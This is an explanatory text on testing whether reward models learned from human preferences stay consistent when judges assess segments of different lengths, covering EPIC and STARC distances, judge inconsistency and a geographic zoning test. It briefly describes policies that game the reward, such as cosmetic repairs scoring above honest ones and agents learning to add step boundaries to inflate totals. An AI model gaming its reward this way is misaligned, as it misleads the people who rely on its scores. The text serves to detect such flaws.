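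1. Store a few hundred runs from several policies, including weak ones and any known cheats, and use the same runs throughout.
2. Have people judge the runs in units of one, five and twenty steps. For the five-step units, collect another set of judgements with every boundary two steps later.
3. Fit one reward model to each set of judgements, using the same network, the same aggregation rule and the same discount per step.
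4. Compare the models' scores, then train a policy on each model and compare the policies.

Two unit lengths are enough to reveal a difference, but a third helps show where it starts. Shifting the unit boundaries separates a zoning effect from a scale effect. It is best to assign judges to units at random, because someone who has seen how a run ends can't judge its third step without that knowledge. The wording of the question should also stay the same, since rewording alone changed people's answers in the delivery game.

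People must be able to judge clips of every length used in the test. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a human study that limited clips to 200 steps. The researchers found that 50-step clips were too short to assess behaviour, while much longer clips tend to be harder for reward learning methods.

Models trained on longer units may also disagree with those trained on shorter units because they have fewer labels. To check this, the developer can train each model on half of its labels and then on all of them. If models for different units move closer together as the data grow, the shortage of labels probably explains much of the disagreement. If they settle on different rankings, more data won't remove the disagreement.

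### Adding a boundary

In the easiest check, the developer adds a boundary to a stored run without altering its content and sees whether the total score changes. This requires no new judgements.

In the first section, the step scores added up to 3.5 for the honest repair and 3.8 for the cosmetic repair. Suppose the software counts the honest run's edit as two edits, and the model gives each of them 0.9. The honest total rises to 4.4, which ranks the honest run first. This ranking is right, but only because the step count changed. Splitting one of the cosmetic run's good steps would raise its total to 4.7 and reverse the ranking again.

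A change in the total matters most when it is large compared with the usual gap between runs. If every boundary adds 0.2 to the total and all runs have the same number of boundaries, their ranking stays the same, at least until a policy learns to add more boundaries.

A boundary in the text, such as a blank line, is part of the reward model's input, and the model may have learned to score blank lines themselves. To separate this effect from the effect of changing the unit, the developer can first change only where the software reads off a score, and then add the blank lines.

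### Joining two segments

The judges also need checking, because rewards from different units can agree if the value of a joined segment is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose segments s and s′ start from the same point, t follows s, and t′ follows s′. One group of judges compares s with s′. A second group sees all four segments but compares only t with t′. A third group compares the joined segments, s followed by t and s′ followed by t′.

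If the logistic formula holds, a preference with probability p corresponds to a difference in value of ln(p / (1 − p)). Assmus and colleagues use the same conversion in their training method, after asking several evaluators to compare each pair. In a constructed example where all segments have the same length, judges prefer s 73% of the time and t 62% of the time, which correspond to differences of about 1 and 0.5.

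| How judges combine the parts | Difference for the joined segments | Preference for s followed by t |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 1.5 | 82% |
| Average them | 0.75 | 68% |
| Count only the last part | 0.5 | 62% |

About 300 answers to each question would usually be enough to tell whether the judges add the parts or average them. It would take many more to tell whether they average the parts or count only the last one. If the judges don't add, the disagreement comes from them, and a better network won't remove it.

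### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward models can give very different numbers and still rank all policies the same way, so subtracting one set of scores from the other is a poor comparison. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores harmless differences. It first replaces each reward R with

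C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. This makes any potential shaping cancel out. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test transitions, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for exactly opposite rewards.

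EPIC gives a distance of 0 between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, or a constant added to every step. The two rewards for the robot at the door are therefore at distance 0, although an agent that maximises only its next reward would behave differently under them. Gleave and colleagues assume tasks that never end, where adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. If episodes can end early, adding a constant can change the best behaviour, and EPIC can miss this difference unless the test transitions include zero-reward steps after the end of the task.

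A small EPIC distance limits how much return the agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. The limit is

16K × (typical size of the reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy uses a transition more often than the test data do. With a typical reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the limit is 16K. A reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100 in such a task, so the guarantee is useful only if K is small.

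Gleave and colleagues show why K matters with a reward called Mirage, in a task where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward almost everywhere, but is higher near a false goal that the agent rarely visits. The table compares Mirage with a reward model learned from preferences.

| Source of test transitions | Distance of Mirage from the true reward | Distance of the learned model from the true reward |
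|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

Mirage looks like the better reward when the transitions come from either policy alone, but agents trained on it had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the learned model and −5.2 for the true reward. The stored runs should therefore come from several policies.

EPIC also averages over pairs of states that could never follow one another. For a chat assistant, these would include a jump from one conversation into an unrelated one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that scoring such pairs evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem that a developer may have samples of only a few of the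 possible transitions.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that fit this question more closely. One version replaces each of the two rewards with the advantage of a fixed policy, such as acting at random, divides each advantage by its overall size, and measures the distance between the results. Like EPIC, STARC distances do not change under potential shaping or positive scaling. They also do not depend on how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes, as long as the expected reward stays the same, so a bet that pays 1 or 0 with equal chances counts the same as one that always pays 0.5.

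Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Apart from noise, scale-consistency requires this same ranking. They also prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, whereas EPIC provides neither guarantee when the loss is measured relative to the range of possible returns. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

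In larger environments, the distance between two rewards must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far too high. In a simulated task with a robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself and got an estimate of 0.90, although the correct distance was 0. The estimate for an exactly opposite reward was 1.71. These estimates put the rewards in the expected order, but a developer who saw only the 0.90 might have concluded that the unit had changed the reward. It would be safer to compare such an estimate with the distance between two models trained on separate judgements of the same unit.

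EPIC and STARC both need a reward for every transition. They can still be used when people judge units of different lengths, as long as every model scores single steps, as in the procedure of Christiano and colleagues. If one model scores only whole runs, the developer can instead correlate the models' totals for the same runs. Gleave and colleagues found that this simpler measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, because shaping changes a run's total by an amount that depends on its starting state. Comparing runs of the same task from the same start avoids much of this problem.

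### Scoring each policy with the other models

Training pushes a policy toward whatever its reward model scores highest, so the developer should also compare the reward models on those high-scoring outputs. The developer can do this by training a policy on each reward model and scoring every policy with all the reward models.

In the example of checks with a delayed benefit, the reward model's weight for adding a check was −1 with a one-step unit, 0 with a two-step unit and +0.5 with a four-step unit. The table shows the scores of three policies on a five-step task.

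| Scored by | Never check | Check half the time | Always check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model, weight −1 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Two-step model, weight 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-step model, weight +0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Original labels | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

A policy scores highest under the one-step model if it never checks, and under the four-step model if it always checks. All policies score the same under the two-step model, so training on it could produce any of them, including one that checks half the time.

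The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so we can't compare the loss of 5 in the first row directly with the loss of 2.5 in the third. We can compare them after dividing each loss by the range of its row. The four-step model's best policy then loses 100% of the range under the one-step model, and the reverse is also true. The two-step model has a range of zero, so we can't divide its loss this way. The developer should report this case separately, because a model that scores everything equally shows zero loss for any policy. EPIC can't handle this model either, because correlation with a constant is undefined, but STARC can. If STARC uses the same measure of size for scaling and distance, the two-step model is at distance 1 from each of the others, which are at distance 2 from one another.

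Training policies takes a lot of compute, and a policy may score badly because its training failed, not because the rewards differ. Two rewards can also lead to the same policy only because of the environment used. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid that have the same best policy when the agent's moves always work, but different best policies when it can slip near a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, so measuring distances can reveal a difference that comparing policies in one environment would miss.

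### Allowing for ordinary disagreement

People sometimes change their minds when they repeat a comparison, even when the unit stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% if they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% if slightly better. So a 32% reversal rate after changing the unit would be no more than we would expect from repeating such comparisons with the same unit.

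Developers therefore need repeated questions in the test itself. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a simple way to get them, which is to have the same person label some items twice. The paper uses these repeated labels to monitor the quality of annotators' work, but they can also serve as a baseline for testing the effect of the unit. If different people judge different units, the baseline should come from different people judging the same unit. For comparisons between fitted models, the baseline is the disagreement between two models trained on separate judgements of the same unit.

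Suppose two models for different units rank 400 pairs of runs, and 10% of the pairs come out in opposite orders. The standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose two models for the same unit disagree on 7% of another 400 pairs. The excess is 3 points with a standard error of about 2, so it is weak evidence that the unit matters. A report of the 10% alone would make the evidence look much stronger. Even these errors are too small if many pairs share the same runs or judges, because the results are then not independent.

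Subtracting the baseline works best if repeat disagreement is random, but it may not be. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied two sets of human ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In one set, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, people who rated similar prompts less consistently also rated content about 13 points less harmful out of 100. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

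The direction of the reversals is therefore worth reporting as well as their number. If polish has no effect, about 20 out of 40 reversals should favour the run with the more polished summary. If 32 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, even when the overall excess is small. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely contain repeated items, so developers will usually have to collect them. The researchers think even a small repeated subset would be useful.

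### What researchers have tried

Knox and colleagues came close to covering the full range of lengths by simulating judgements of clips from 1 to 20 steps. But they generated new clips for each length and scored the resulting policies only with the true reward. Two reward models could do equally well on that measure and still rank many other policies differently.

Taranovic and colleagues controlled the amount of behaviour better by doubling the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 when they shortened the clips from 64 steps to 32. Policies trained on step scores got much worse as the judged clips grew from one step to about 16, and stayed poor for longer clips. Policies trained on clip totals were much more stable. Here too, they measured task success and did not compare the reward models with each other.

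In their other test, described in the section on games and robots, shortening only the stretches used for policy training from 64 steps to 8 lowered success from 78.2% to 64.3%. To measure how well the trained policies matched the expert that had supplied the preferences, they also calculated the rank correlation between the probabilities that the expert and the trained policy gave to the actions in 1,000 clips per task. It averaged 0.22 for policies trained on clip totals and 0.05 for those trained on step scores. Both averages are low, and the results varied a lot between tasks. For opening a drawer, the correlation was 0.03 with clip totals and −0.34 with step scores. For pulling a lever, clip totals did worse, at −0.26 compared with −0.10.

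The fall in success has several possible explanations:

- The model may have divided credit wrongly among the steps, which is the explanation that Taranovic and colleagues favour.
- Errors in step scores may be random and partly cancel out in a longer total.
- Since actions in the same clip tended to be similar in quality, a long total also indicated how skilled the policy behind it was.
- The method adjusts its weights so that about 10% of the data effectively count in each update, and that 10% may be a different selection of behaviour when the stretches are shorter.

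Shuffling actions of different quality within the clips would help test the third explanation, and keeping the weighting fixed would help test the fourth. The experiment can't show whether people judge shorter clips by a different standard, because the simulated judge always added up the same step values. Ten people also gave preferences for two of the tasks, but the tests that varied length didn't use their judgements.

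### A test from geography

*S-maup* (Duque, Laniado and Polo, 2018) presents a significance test from geography for sensitivity to zoning. It tests how far areas can be merged before a variable's distribution changes noticeably. The test needs only the number of original areas, the number of regions after merging, and the spatial autocorrelation, which measures how much neighbouring areas resemble each other. The statistic ranges from close to 0 for a variable that is insensitive to merging to close to 1 for a very sensitive one.

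Duque and colleagues generated artificial maps to find out how large the statistic must be to count as significant. They merged each map's areas at random in 30 ways and kept the map only if none of the mergers changed the variance significantly. They used the statistic's values on 1,000 such maps as the baseline. For a variable with almost no spatial autocorrelation, merging 1,000 areas into 400 regions gave a value of 0.240, far above the 5% threshold of 0.052. Merging them into 800 regions gave 0.012, which was not significant.

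They applied the test to wages, schooling and work experience in 206 South African municipalities. At a 10% threshold, the variables kept their distributions with as few as 136 regions, but not with the country's 52 districts or 9 provinces. They then merged the municipalities into 136 regions in 1,000 random ways. For each regression coefficient, at least 98.7% of the estimates stayed within the original 95% confidence interval.

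A developer would need to change S-maup in several ways to apply it to an agent's runs. Units in a run are intervals of time, so the simulations would have to cut sequences at random points and use autocorrelation over time. S-maup also assumes that a region's value is the average of its areas' values, while rewards are usually summed. More importantly, it tests one variable at a time, and the error in the checks example was in the relation between two variables. A version for rewards would refit the model after each random division and test whether its weights or its ranking of policies had changed. It would still miss changes in the judges' standards unless people judged the new units directly.

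### After a model passes

A failed test can refute scale-consistency if the excess disagreement is large enough, but a pass is weaker evidence. Models trained on one-step, five-step and twenty-step units may agree with one another and still disagree with a model trained on ten-step units. Huang's theorem about maps implies that no finite number of zonings can prove a correlation stable, and there is no reason to expect stability to be easier to prove for rewards.

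Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models from different methods or data and grouping those that are close together, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be correct. One could do the same with reward models trained on different evaluation units. But models that agree could share a mistake, for instance if a polished summary impresses judges whatever the length of the unit they evaluate.

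A pass also applies only to behaviour like that in the stored runs. Training may lead the policy to something like the false goal in Mirage, or teach it to place its step boundaries differently. The developer should repeat the test on the trained agent's runs, with new judgements. Holding back one unit length until then would help, because nobody will have adjusted the reward model to pass at that length.
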